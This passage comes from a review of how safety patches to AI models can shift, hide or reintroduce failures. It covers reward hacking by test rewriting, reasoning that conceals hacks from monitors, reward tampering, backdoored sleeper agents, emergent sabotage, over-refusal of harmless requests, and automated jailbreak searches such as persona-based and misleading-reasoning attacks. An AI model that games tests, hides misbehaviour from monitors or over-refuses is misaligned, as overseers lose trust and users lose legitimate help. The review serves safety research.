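A weaker patch causes fewer side effects but leaves more of the original problem. When Alavi edited half of the simulated training data, only 35% of the predicted declines occurred. The unedited half still rewarded the classifier for using the shortcuts that the edits covered, so those shortcuts kept some weight and continued to cancel the others. In the networks trained on cats and dogs, worst-group accuracy was 40.3% when all four shortcuts were covered in half the pictures and 70.9% when they were covered in every picture.

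A cue's influence can also survive inside a network after the cue is removed. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran classifiers on a picture and on a copy with one cue removed. A neural network processes a picture in a series of layers, and at each layer they replaced the values at the cue's location with those from the copy. In the early layers, this largely undid the cue's effect on the answer. In 86% to 93% of cases, the replacement stopped working beyond some layer, typically around 60% of the way through the network. By then the cue's influence had spread to other parts of the network, so a correction applied only near the end may leave much of it in place.

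On UrbanCars, removing the cue from the picture raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 63.8%, but it cut accuracy from 98.3% to 90.7% on pictures where the cues matched the car. The loss of helpful cues or flaws in the edited pictures could explain the drop. Resetting the values at a layer chosen for each picture did better on both measures, with 77.3% worst-group accuracy and 96.5% on pictures where the cues matched.

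#### Finding the right edits

Most of these experiments began with a list of exact edits. With such a list, PEEL raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 94.1% and nearly eliminated the side effects that Li and colleagues had found. Alavi also tried a version in which AI models guessed the shortcuts from the classifier's mistakes and an image generator made the edits, which reached 72.0%. The guesses were often good, but on the three sets of pictures where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

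A program that learned to generate its own edits did worse. In cat and dog pictures, it covered most of the image with a meaningless pattern, and the validator usually accepted the result. Across the cat, dog and bird pictures, the validator accepted between 79% and 92% of the edits that damaged the core. Even with a perfect validator, the program found almost no useful edits.

### From image classifiers to language models

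The same mechanism could affect a safety patch. Suppose an assistant has learned three cues for refusing requests about cars. The core cue is whether the person intends theft, with a salience of 1. The shortcuts are criminal vocabulary, such as "steal" (2.5), and the absence of a stated profession (2). A thief who claims to be a locksmith but uses the word "steal" gets a refusal, because 1 + 2.5 − 2 is above zero.

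Novelists then complain that the assistant refuses harmless requests that contain the word "steal". The company trains it to ignore such words, and it refuses fewer harmless requests. But the thief's request now has a margin of 1 − 2 = −1, so the assistant answers it. The false profession had the same weight before this training, but the word "steal" outweighed it. Repeating the earlier attacks would reveal the problem only if one of them combined the false profession with criminal vocabulary.

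None of the experiments by Li and colleagues, Alavi or Wang and Lu measured unsafe behaviour, so they don't show whether real assistants behave like this. Their classifiers chose between fixed categories, while a language model writes open-ended text, and its cues may interact instead of adding together. Its developers also have no complete list of the cues it uses. A model trained to pursue a reward may switch tactics because the old one is no longer rewarded after a patch, which is a different mechanism from losing a helpful cue.

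Alavi tested language models on a task unrelated to safety. BERT, an early language model, learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After ordinary training, it scored 59.0% on a harder test containing pairs in which shortcuts, such as the same words appearing in both sentences, suggest the wrong answer. An automated search then chose ways of rewriting the training sentences, one after another. BERT's score fell to 56.6% after it trained on the first kind of rewriting, which made the second sentence wordier, but rose to 62.3% after six kinds.

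The initial fall looks like the Whac-A-Mole effect, but it was only 2.4 points, averaged over three runs whose scores varied by about a point. Choosing the edits in sequence had no clear advantage over training on all 12 available kinds of rewriting from the start, which gave scores of 63.3% and 64.7% with two versions of the training method after the same number of steps.

*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts that language models pick up from examples in their prompts, lists measuring how coexisting shortcuts affect one another as future work. A broader survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), warns that tests for known shortcuts can show that a model avoids them, but not that it now uses the right features. A developer could test an assistant on harmful requests with every combination of the known cues, before and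 after each patch. Three cues would require testing eight combinations, but 20 would require more than a million.

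## What a safety patch does to the model

The image classifiers made new mistakes because their developers removed a shortcut that had been cancelling out another. A language model can go wrong after a patch for other reasons. It may reach the same result in a different way, or continue the behaviour without showing the sign that testers look for. The patch may also have side effects, such as making the model less willing to answer harmless questions or weakening an earlier patch.

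### Switching to another shortcut

Like the attacking models in automated red-teaming, many assistants learn partly through reinforcement learning. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as a model discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Sometimes the developer has to rewrite faulty rules for giving rewards, and sometimes the rules are reasonable but the developer has to fix a bug or omission in the training environment.

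Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on hard problems and rewards it for the share of tests its program passes. When the assistant tries to solve a problem properly, it passes 40% of the tests on average. It can pass all of them by rewriting the tests, or 90% by storing the expected answers instead of calculating them. The company notices the rewritten tests and starts subtracting 1 from the reward whenever the assistant rewrites them. Later it does the same for stored answers.

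| Behaviour | Reward before any patch | After a penalty for rewriting tests | After penalties for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the tests | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Storing the expected answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Solving the problem | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

After the first patch, storing answers gets the most reward, so further training favours it. After the second, solving the problem gets the most reward, and the assistant stops switching shortcuts. If the assistant had been able to pass 95% of the tests by solving problems, one patch would have been enough. So a patch leads to new cheating only if some remaining shortcut gets more reward than honest work.

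*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes this mechanism in a real model. The model couldn't get enough reward by solving problems, so it shifted to rewriting tests for the same reward. But training only strengthens behaviours the model has tried, so a shortcut it never tries can't become dominant.

A developer would like to know when a repaired reward is safe to train on. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a strict definition from Skalse and colleagues. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, or ways of behaving, π and π′, such that

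J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards under the two functions. If the first function is the company's reward and the second is the true value of the work, this means that the assistant can score higher by doing worse. Storing answers instead of solving problems does exactly that until the second patch. Ruling it out for every pair of policies is a lot to ask, and the guarantee in *Repairing Reward Functions* covers just two policies, the best one under the repaired reward and a reference policy. Under its conditions, the first can't score higher than the second while doing worse work.

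### Nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued that this switching would be a problem for anyone who tries to make an AI safe by penalising one bad behaviour after another. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates the argument with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. Once it is capable enough to consider giving people heroin, its programmers add a penalty for that. The AI turns to cocaine, then to a drug that isn't on the prohibited list, then to paying humans to administer heroin, and then to an advertising campaign for it. Another penalty seems to solve the problem, but the AI keeps improving until its programmers can no longer change it, and it then considers altering people's brains directly.

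The argument has three premises:

1. The AI is searching for whatever best meets some criterion. If the programmers block an option X, the search may find a similar option X′ that meets the criterion for the same reason.
2. The range of options is too rich for the programmers to be sure they have described every relevant alternative. In noughts and crosses they could check every square, but no one can list every drug or trick that would work like heroin.
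3. The criterion doesn't fully capture what the programmers value. Chess is also too rich to search completely, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches, because the rules define exactly what counts as winning.

The first premise fits reinforcement learning even if the finished model has no goals of its own, because the training process is itself a search. The second fits most programming work. Whether the third fits depends on the task. A thorough set of tests that the assistant can't change comes close to defining a correct program, but nothing similar defines a helpful answer.

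In the story, most of the new trouble comes when the AI becomes more capable and has more options. A patch that passes many rounds of testing on one model may therefore fail on its successor.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that maximising a goal while ruling out bad solutions one at a time "looks totally doomed". He therefore didn't expect sensible developers to build such a system, and saw the argument as a reason to reject the whole design. Yudkowsky suspected that they disagreed about whether advanced AI systems, whatever their design, will end up maximising something over a wide range of options. Yudkowsky preferred an AI that chooses only from kinds of action its programmers have approved, instead of from everything they haven't yet prohibited.

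### The argument against iterative design

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, makes a broader argument about trial and error:

1. In most technical fields, people succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it.
2. If this also works for advanced AI, humanity probably survives, because people can usually fix the problems they can see.
3. If AI does kill everyone, it will therefore probably be because the loop failed, so safety research should concentrate on the ways it could fail.

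This is an argument about where to direct research, and it doesn't establish how likely the loop is to fail. Wentworth relies on examples for that. In one, a software executive pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. They stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard shows fewer of them while customers have as many problems as before. Wentworth thinks training on human approval has the same flaw, because it fixes some problems but also favours mistakes that people tend to overlook.

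The loop can also fail because nobody knows what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm took decades to appear, and no laboratory test would have revealed it. Some goals are also hard to measure. It is much harder to test whether an AI has helped someone work out what is true than whether it has persuaded them.

Yudkowsky's programmers keep finding new failures, so if he is right, a developer should expect a long series of patches. The executive in Wentworth's scenario stops finding them. If that happens, the series may be short and end with a test that finds no failures even though some remain.

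Wentworth considers the objection that real organisations hide problems all the time and humanity has survived, and answers that twentieth-century technology was too weak to wipe people out. Another objection is that the loop can partly work. Developers can often reproduce a dangerous problem in a small or deliberately flawed model, study it safely and try again. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 reply, asks whether developers could start with an AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully extend that acceptance to all situations. Even this reply calls trying to build a superintelligence of that kind reckless and likely to fail.

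### What happened when researchers blocked a shortcut

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested switching directly in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a coding model with an incomplete set of tests that left three ways to cheat, and used a second, complete set, kept out of training, to check whether the programs worked. When about 40% of the model's answers were hacks, they made several copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward. For three copies, they closed two loopholes and left the third open.

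After 60 more training steps, these copies used the remaining trick in 49%, 54% and 61% of their answers, and it made up 85% to 91% of their hacks. In the original run, with all three loopholes open, the total hacking rate levelled off at about 65%, which is too low for more than one trick to have been this common. For at least two of the three tricks, blocking the other two must therefore have made the model use the remaining one more often.

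Training changes a model even without a patch, so comparing the patched model with a copy saved beforehand would mix the effects of the patch with those of further training. To separate them, a developer also needs a copy that has trained for just as long without the patch. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

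Beigi and colleagues switched another copy of the model to a reward based on the complete tests, so only working programs earned a high reward. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the share of programs that passed both sets of tests rose towards 49%.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar result without a perfect reward. A penalty for detected hacks held the hacking rate below 20%, and the model's performance on the real task recovered and went on improving. Filtering examples of cheating out of the earlier training data kept the rate near zero throughout. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise recommends structural changes, such as making rewards more detailed and updating evaluators as the model changes, over ad-hoc patches.

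#### From mild cheating to serious cheating

Cheating can spread from one kind of task to another. According to *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, after a model was trained to hack rewards on tasks where this did minor harm, its rate of successful hacking rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where it did serious harm. One might hope that training away the mild cheating would remove the serious cheating too.

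In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering users to altering a checklist. In a later task, the model edited the code that calculated its own reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, something it had never had a chance to do in training. Training it not to game the earlier tasks made the tampering rarer but didn't end it.

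At the original rate, a team that made 500 attempts would have had about a 50% chance of seeing no tampering. After the patch, the team would have been less likely to see any. The remaining tampering was therefore an old failure that the patch had only partly removed, not a new behaviour that the model had switched to.

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) found a larger gap. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage research code. Safety training on chat-style requests made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model acts through software tools.

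The agentic misbehaviour was there before the safety training, but anyone who tested only conversations would have missed it. More varied safety training worked, as did preventing the cheating in the first place. These findings support Wentworth's worry about tests that don't reveal the problem, but they also show that developers who know where to look can fix it.

It is still uncertain how general the spread is. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the experiments on open models. The models consistently learned to hack rewards, but the wider misbehaviour was severe in some tests and absent or rare in others.

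*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This counts against the idea that greater capability must bring more cheating, but only if the remaining cheating is as easy to detect as before.

### When a patch removes the warning sign

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers check this text for signs of misbehaviour, often with the help of another model. If they train the model to avoid those signs, it may keep misbehaving without showing them.

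Google did this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. The run was small and no released model came from it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on the model of that name:

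- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number rose by 26%, as signs of hacking in the solutions did. A monitor that reads only the reasoning could have detected about 89 of the first 100 hacks and 80 of the later 126. The developer would see a 10% decline in detected hacks, although total hacks had risen and silent hacks had roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

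In a comparable run after Google had removed the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the earlier drop in mentions. The rise in hacking may have another cause, since hacking often increases during training with an imperfect reward, as it did in Beigi and colleagues' original run. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

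OpenAI researchers had seen a similar effect in an experiment. According to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), they penalised the model whenever its reasoning set off a monitor for cheating. The model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer showed it. *The Policy Cliff* explains this as a small change in reward causing a sudden change in behaviour. In the coding example, a penalty of 0.09 for rewriting tests would change nothing, because rewriting would still earn 0.91. A penalty of 0.11 would reduce that to 0.89, making storing answers the better choice.

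Models can also write misleading reasoning when nobody has penalised them for mentioning a hack in it. In the open-model experiments, the researchers trained models with a standard penalty for departing from their original behaviour. These models still learned to hack, but their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

#### Behaviour that stops but can return

A patch can also stop a behaviour but leave the model able to resume it quickly. Beigi and colleagues regularly showed their model a fixed set of cheating programs and asked about them. They measured how often it recognised that a program was wrong, that the incomplete tests would accept it, and why. The complete tests reduced hacking from 40% to 3%, but this rate of recognition stayed at about 73%. When they then restored the old reward, hacking reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

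A model needs to know how a test can go wrong to write good tests, and having that knowledge isn't misbehaviour. The hacking really stopped under the correct reward, so this differs from the Google case. But a developer who later trains the model with another imperfect reward should expect it to cheat sooner than a model that never learned to cheat.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared in the prompt. Safety training often failed to remove this behaviour. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its cue more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. Because the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

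These cases don't all fit the same label. The hacking in Google's run was an existing failure that became harder to detect. Silent hacking, counted separately, was a strengthened failure because it already occurred at the start and became more common. In *Sleeper Agents*, the triggered behaviour was a hidden failure throughout. In masking, one failure conceals others, and patching the one that conceals them helps. Here the patch itself conceals the failure, and more of the same patch may make the concealment worse.

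A developer can avoid some of this by measuring the behaviour itself, as Google did when it examined the solutions. The method in *From Rebound to Remedy* measures how closely a model's internal activity resembles hacking and gives less credit to attempts that score above average. As another precaution, it gives no bonus to attempts that score below average, because a bonus could teach the model to lower the measurement instead of solving the problem.

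### Over-refusal

If the training examples for a patch contain many thieves who claim to be locksmiths, the assistant may stop helping real locksmiths too.

Even a small rise in over-refusal can affect many people. Suppose that thieves send 100 of every 100,000 requests about cars, and that a patch raises the assistant's refusal rate from 60% to 95% for their requests and from 1% to 3% for harmless ones. The assistant then refuses 35 more requests from thieves and 1,998 more harmless ones. This is why some automated loops, including Zheng and colleagues' system, reject patches that cause too many refusals.

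The nearest counterpart to over-refusal in outlier detection is swamping, where outliers cause a test to flag ordinary observations. Both errors treat something ordinary as bad because of bad examples nearby. The gear-tooth strength of 2185 stopped looking like an outlier once 1958 was deleted from the data. But over-refusal starts when the developer removes a failure, and removing more failures in the same way tends to make it worse. Over-refusal also changes what the user gets, whereas swamping leaves the flagged observation unchanged.

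XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of over-refusal, with 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38% of them outright. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models with a much larger collection. Models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

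That correlation is across different models, so it doesn't mean that every patch increases over-refusal. In *Multitask Mayhem*, Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) added safety examples from four kinds of task to the training data. Attack success rates fell across a range of tasks, and the models remained as helpful overall as before.

Over-refusal is usually a new problem, or an old one that the patch made worse. A red team that looks only for unsafe answers won't find it, because refusing a harmless request isn't unsafe.

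#### Patches that damage other abilities

A patch can also make a model worse at its work. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints to wrong answers, then tried several ways to remove the behaviour. They measured cheating as the share of questions that a model answered correctly without the hint but changed to the suggested wrong answer with it.

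One method, gradient ascent, trains a model away from examples of the unwanted behaviour. In the smaller of two models, it reduced cheating from 71.9% to 0.6%, the lowest figure for any method. But when a hint was present, the model answered only 0.7% of questions correctly. It had stopped giving the suggested answer without going back to the right one. A developer who measured only cheating would have chosen this patch over one that reduced cheating to 1.6% and had the model answering 48.1% of questions correctly.

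*Countdown-Code* describes a similar problem with two patches that changed the prompt during training. Both reduced hacking, but performance on the real task fell to zero with the stricter patch and settled near 40% with the other.

### When later training undoes a patch

Developers often keep training a model after a safety patch, to improve its reasoning or prepare it for a particular job. Even if the new data are harmless, this training changes some of the weights that the patch adjusted.

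He and colleagues patched the larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, in several ways, then trained it on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples and measured how much cheating came back. In a harsher test, they trained the patched model on 2,000 new examples of cheating instead.

| Patch | Cheating right after the patch | After unrelated reasoning training | After new examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on correct answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
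| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Before any patch, the model cheated on 70.3% of questions. PEARL, He and colleagues' own method, often starts the model partway through a cheating answer and rewards it for recovering and finishing correctly. Earlier research found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, so a model that gets past them may continue as if it had never had the training.

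Unrelated training roughly doubled the cheating in all three cases, but most of the patch's effect remained. Before He and colleagues taught the original model to cheat, it followed the hints on 26.1% of questions. Even with the least durable patch, it ended up cheating less than half as often as that. In the smaller model, cheating after training on correct answers rose only from 3.9% to 4.5%.

Training on insecure computer code made the larger model give harmful answers to unrelated questions 29.5% of the time. An ordinary patch of general safety examples reduced this rate to 3.8%, and PEARL reduced it to 1.0%. Training on unrelated reasoning barely changed these results. After 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rate rose to 14.8% with the ordinary patch but stayed below 2% with PEARL.

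#### Why safety training can be easy to lose

Older experiments found larger losses. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024), Ung, Sun and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on a safety task and an ordinary task, in either order. In the worst case when the safety task came first, accuracy on questions about social bias fell from 98% to 51% after training on common-sense questions. The largest loss on an ordinary task, when it came first, was 17 percentage points.

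The losses were also uneven. In one experiment, the model's accuracy at recognising toxic statements fell by 38 points on average but by about 48 points for statements about Muslims, so a developer who checked only the average would have underestimated the loss for those statements.

Ung and colleagues think that the shape of the training result may explain why some tasks are easier to forget. Training looks for weights that give a low loss, a measure of the model's errors. If later training moves the weights by a distance *d*, the loss on the earlier task rises by at most about

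½ρd²

where ρ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the original weights. The same small change in weights therefore does more damage where ρ is large. Two of the three safety tasks had a much larger ρ than the ordinary tasks. The third was a dialogue task with a low ρ, and the model forgot little of it, losing between 1 and 4 points. With only six tasks, this is suggestive but not strong evidence about safety training in general.

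Jan and colleagues looked at which kinds of harmful request become easier. They trained models on 1,000 harmless samples of computer code and tested them with about 50 harmful requests of each kind. The attack success rates were:

| Harmful requests | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Writing code | 12% | 48% | 39% | 90% |
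| Translation | 92% | 96% | 29% | 100% |
| Classification | 52% | 61% | 80% | 91% |

Harmless training didn't always weaken the safeguards. GPT-4o-mini's rate for harmful code fell from 12% to 6% after it was trained on translations. The models tested date from 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models.

If the later training is itself a patch, the increases are strengthened failures. A patch for one failure can also partly undo the patch for another, and the developer will notice only by repeating the old tests. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studies a related case in which training a model to show one behaviour brings out another that nobody had targeted. It tests whether unlearning the second behaviour beforehand prevents this, which requires the developer to know in advance which behaviour to expect.

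GPT-4o-mini already answered 92% of harmful translation requests before Jan and colleagues trained it, but developers who tested only written text would have missed this failure. The model had a perfect score on that test before the training on code, and still had one afterwards, even though the training had quadrupled its rate of writing harmful programs.

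## Experiments that ran the loop for several rounds

Masking, lost cues and side effects could each cause something unexpected to appear in a later round. Experiments that run the whole loop can test how often this happens. People wrote the attacks in the early experiments, while a model writes them in most recent ones.

### Loops with human attackers

Dinan and colleagues began with a classifier trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. In each of three rounds, crowdworkers wrote 1,000 offensive messages that got past the classifier, and the researchers retrained it on them. "Offensive" meant unsuitable for a friendly conversation with someone you just met online. Each worker could earn up to five points for getting messages past the classifier, with two tries per point. The average score fell from 4.56 in round one to 2.56 in round two and 1.6 in round three.

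The attacks used less profanity than ordinary offensive messages, but most of that difference arose before the first patch. When Dinan and colleagues asked workers for offensive messages with no classifier to beat, 18.2% contained profanity. The figure was 2.6% in round one and 1.2% in round three. The original classifier already caught most swearing, so workers had to be subtler from the start. In a sample of 100 messages from round one, 19 used figurative language and 23 used negation, compared with 11 and 12 in a sample written without a classifier to beat. The patches may have made the attacks subtler still, since the share containing the word "not" rose from 5.8% in round one to 9.8% in round three.

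The messages' results on the original classifier suggest that most of the later failures existed before the patches. Patching still helped, as the patched classifier caught 59% of the round-two messages that fooled the original and 78% of those in round three.

Dinan and colleagues then changed the task. Workers saw part of a conversation and had to continue it offensively, which let them use messages that look harmless alone. For example, they could reply "Yes, you should definitely do it!" to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves. The average score went back up to 2.89, and the latest classifier caught only 19% of the messages that fooled the original. The patches had not created this weakness, since 98% of the messages that got past the latest classifier also got past the original. Workers found these messages because the new task gave them another way to attack.

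The patches also caused a problem similar to over-refusal, which could not be detected from the workers' scores. On the original Wikipedia test, 15% of the comments that the first classifier flagged were harmless. After three rounds of patches, that share had risen to 29%.

#### Twenty rounds

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran the loop for much longer, on a task unrelated to safety. A model read a paragraph and a sentence and decided whether the sentence definitely followed from the paragraph. Crowdworkers wrote 550 sentences per round for a set of ten paragraphs, and other workers checked the correct answers. One group of writers earned bonuses for fooling a model that the researchers retrained after every round, a second group tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote sentences without a model to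 fool.

The unchanged model served as a control. Workers fooled it at a roughly constant rate for all twenty rounds, while the rate for the retrained model fell. The retraining therefore caused the fall, rather than the workers becoming tired or running out of ideas.

Sentences written to fool the retrained model became more complicated over time. In round twenty, a worker with no model to fool wrote "michael faraday's mother was named margaret". A worker facing the retrained model wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which a reader has to infer.

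To test the results independently, three of the researchers and five other experts wrote about 1,000 new sentences on the same paragraphs without trying them on a model. A model trained on the retrained group's sentences from all twenty rounds answered 84.4% correctly, making 26% fewer errors than a model trained on ordinary sentences. People answered 93.2% correctly. For the first four rounds, however, ordinary sentences produced the better model. An earlier study by Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round and found that adversarial data helped only on adversarial tests. The two results are compatible if the wider benefit takes several rounds to appear.

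The benefit was limited to the ten paragraphs. On two standard datasets of other texts, all the final models did about as well as the starting model.

Wallace and colleagues did not report testing the original model on the later sentences, so they have no direct evidence of whether it would have failed on them too. A further experiment suggests that it would have failed on many of them. They trained a different model, ALBERT, on each group's sentences. Its accuracy reached 83.1% with the ordinary sentences and 85.8% with those aimed at the retrained model. If the later sentences had only exploited flaws that retraining created in the retrained model, they should not have helped ALBERT more than ordinary sentences did.

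#### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Phi-3's developers combined human and automated attacks. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* reports that on the red team's prompts, the final models gave 75% fewer harmful answers on average than models without the safety training. The paper gives the number of rounds only as "several".

Running the red team's prompts on the untreated models comes close to a saved-model comparison, but Microsoft grouped the results by type of harm, not by the round in which the team used each prompt. The results therefore show that the loop removed many failures, but not whether the failures found in later rounds were already present in the untreated models.

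A later model in the series, Phi-3.5-MoE, usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks in all four languages that Microsoft tested. Testers could still get it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech by role-playing with it over several turns. They had already used multi-turn attacks on Phi-3.

The loop also left some models cautious. Phi-3-small refused 26% of the harmless requests in XSTest, while a Llama 3 model of similar size refused 2%. But it also refused more of the harmful requests, 96.5% compared with 81.5% for the Llama 3 model.

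### Loops in which a model attacks

Ge and colleagues automated both the attacks and the retraining for the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. An attacking model started from about 1,700 human-written prompts and wrote variations on prompts that had worked before. Reward models then scored the target model's answers for safety and helpfulness. The attacker trained on prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, and the target trained on its own answers that scored well on both measures.

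The share of fresh attacks that succeeded rose slightly to 31.9% in round two, then fell to 20.3% in round three and 10.2% in round four. Both the attacker and the target were trained between rounds, so the rise in round two could reflect a better attacker, new weaknesses in the target or both. Running the round-two attacks on the round-one target would have helped to separate these explanations, but Ge and colleagues did not report doing so.

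After the loop, unsafe answers on the researchers' own fixed test had fallen by 85%, from 31.4% to 4.8%. On a set of prompts from Anthropic not used in the loop, they had fallen by 74%, from 26.7% to 6.9%.

The researchers used the same reward model to select the training data and to score these tests, and human annotators found less improvement. On the researchers' own test, the humans judged 17.2% of answers unsafe before the loop and 8.0% after it, a reduction of about 54%. They judged fewer answers unsafe than the reward model did before the loop, but more afterwards. Training may have mainly removed the unsafe answers that the reward model could detect. On Anthropic's prompts, however, the humans still judged fewer answers unsafe than the reward model did after the loop.

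Ge and colleagues stopped after round four because the target had become reasonably safe and so few attacks succeeded that it was hard to collect enough training data. They suggested using other jailbreak methods or human red-teamers to make further progress, so they evidently did not think their attacker had found every weakness.

#### A better attacker and an unchanged target

An attacker that improves over several rounds can find more failures even in an unpatched model. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *MTSA* while training models to withstand attacks spread over a conversation. Their attacking model wrote out its reasoning before each message, then tried tactics such as role-play or splitting a harmful question into innocent-looking parts. It held conversations of up to five turns with targets of about 7 billion parameters, and the attacker and the targets both trained on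 the results for three rounds.

Guo and colleagues trained a target model on replies from the middle of a conversation, whereas many methods train only on the last turn. They generated two alternative replies at the same turn, continued the conversation from each, and rewarded the replies according to how the conversations ended. The target could therefore learn to avoid a reply that looked harmless but led to a harmful one later. They report that the target became safer on single-turn and multi-turn tests.

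After each round, Guo and colleagues also tested the attacker on six models, using 200 harmful requests. Its average success rate rose from 58.1% to 61.1% and then 63.9%. Its success rate against Vicuna-7B, which was not a training target, rose from 51% to 64%. Vicuna had not changed, so the increase came entirely from the attacker.

#### A search with a cap

*ARES* describes a system that builds each attack from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one attack, a forensics expert asks for a realistic example of deepfake evidence for a courtroom demonstration. The system attacks a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters and the reward model that guides its training. If the reward model gives harmful answers high scores, more training with it will not help, so the system repairs the reward model first.

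The search starts with random combinations and then favours components that have worked. It first picks a category, such as academic personas, and then a component within it, such as a computer science professor. Each component has a weight *w*, which is its chance of selection within the category. After a successful attack, the new weight is

min(w × (1 + 0.2 × h/5 + 0.2 × min(r/40, 1)), 0.15)

where *h* is a judge's rating of the answer's harmfulness, from 0 to 5, and *r* is the reward model's score. The system then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It also increases the weight of the whole category, on the assumption that related components are likely to work too.

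A single success can therefore multiply a weight by at most 1.4, and the formula caps the result at 0.15. Suppose a category contains 20 personas, each with a weight of 0.05, and one keeps succeeding with the highest possible scores. It reaches the cap on its fourth success, and the other 19 still get about 85% of the draws. Without the cap, 16 successes in a row would give it more than 90% of the draws.

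The cap limits the masking that happens when one successful attack takes over the search, but it doesn't eliminate the risk. With coefficients of 0.3 instead of 0.2, the search was more likely to collapse onto a few components despite the cap.

The first search collected 4,000 samples, and the repair cut the discovery rate from 63.5% to 4.3%. *ARES* calls the remaining failures "qualitatively different", but nobody tested them on the original model. If they had been just as common before the repair, they would have made up about 170 of the roughly 2,540 vulnerabilities in the first search. That is few enough to overlook, especially in a search that favours whatever works most often. The records from the first round might show whether the original model also had these failures.

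Mistakes by the automated judge could account for part of the remainder. The researchers had people check 100 responses from the first search, and these reviewers disagreed with 4% of the judge's "unsafe" labels. Such mistakes matter little when most attacks succeed, but a few mislabelled safe responses can make up a large part of a failure rate as low as 4.3%.

The repair also reduced unsafe answers to requests from other sources, from 25% to 5% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. But both rounds used single messages from the same list of components, so neither could reveal failures that take a whole conversation to appear.

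### Loops with an acceptance check

Zheng and colleagues ran their automated loop on four models: Qwen3.6-27B, Ministral-3-14B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Safin-1. In each round, the loop used three attack methods and tested possible patches in short trials before training at full scale.

A retrained version could replace the current model only if it met three conditions:

1. Fewer attacks succeeded against it than against the current model, on 128 requests that the researchers had kept out of training.
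2. Its rate of complying with harmless requests was no more than three percentage points below the original model's.
3. Its accuracy at following instructions was also no more than three points below the original model's.

If several versions passed, the system kept the one with the largest safety gain. For the last two conditions, the system compared each version with the original model because small losses could otherwise add up. A patch that lost two points would pass every time if the system compared it only with the previous version.

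If fewer than 5% of the 128 requests still succeed against the current model, the system uses 50 attacks of a different kind, because so few successes leave little room to measure an improvement. These attacks, called H-CoT, insert misleading reasoning to steer a model away from refusing.

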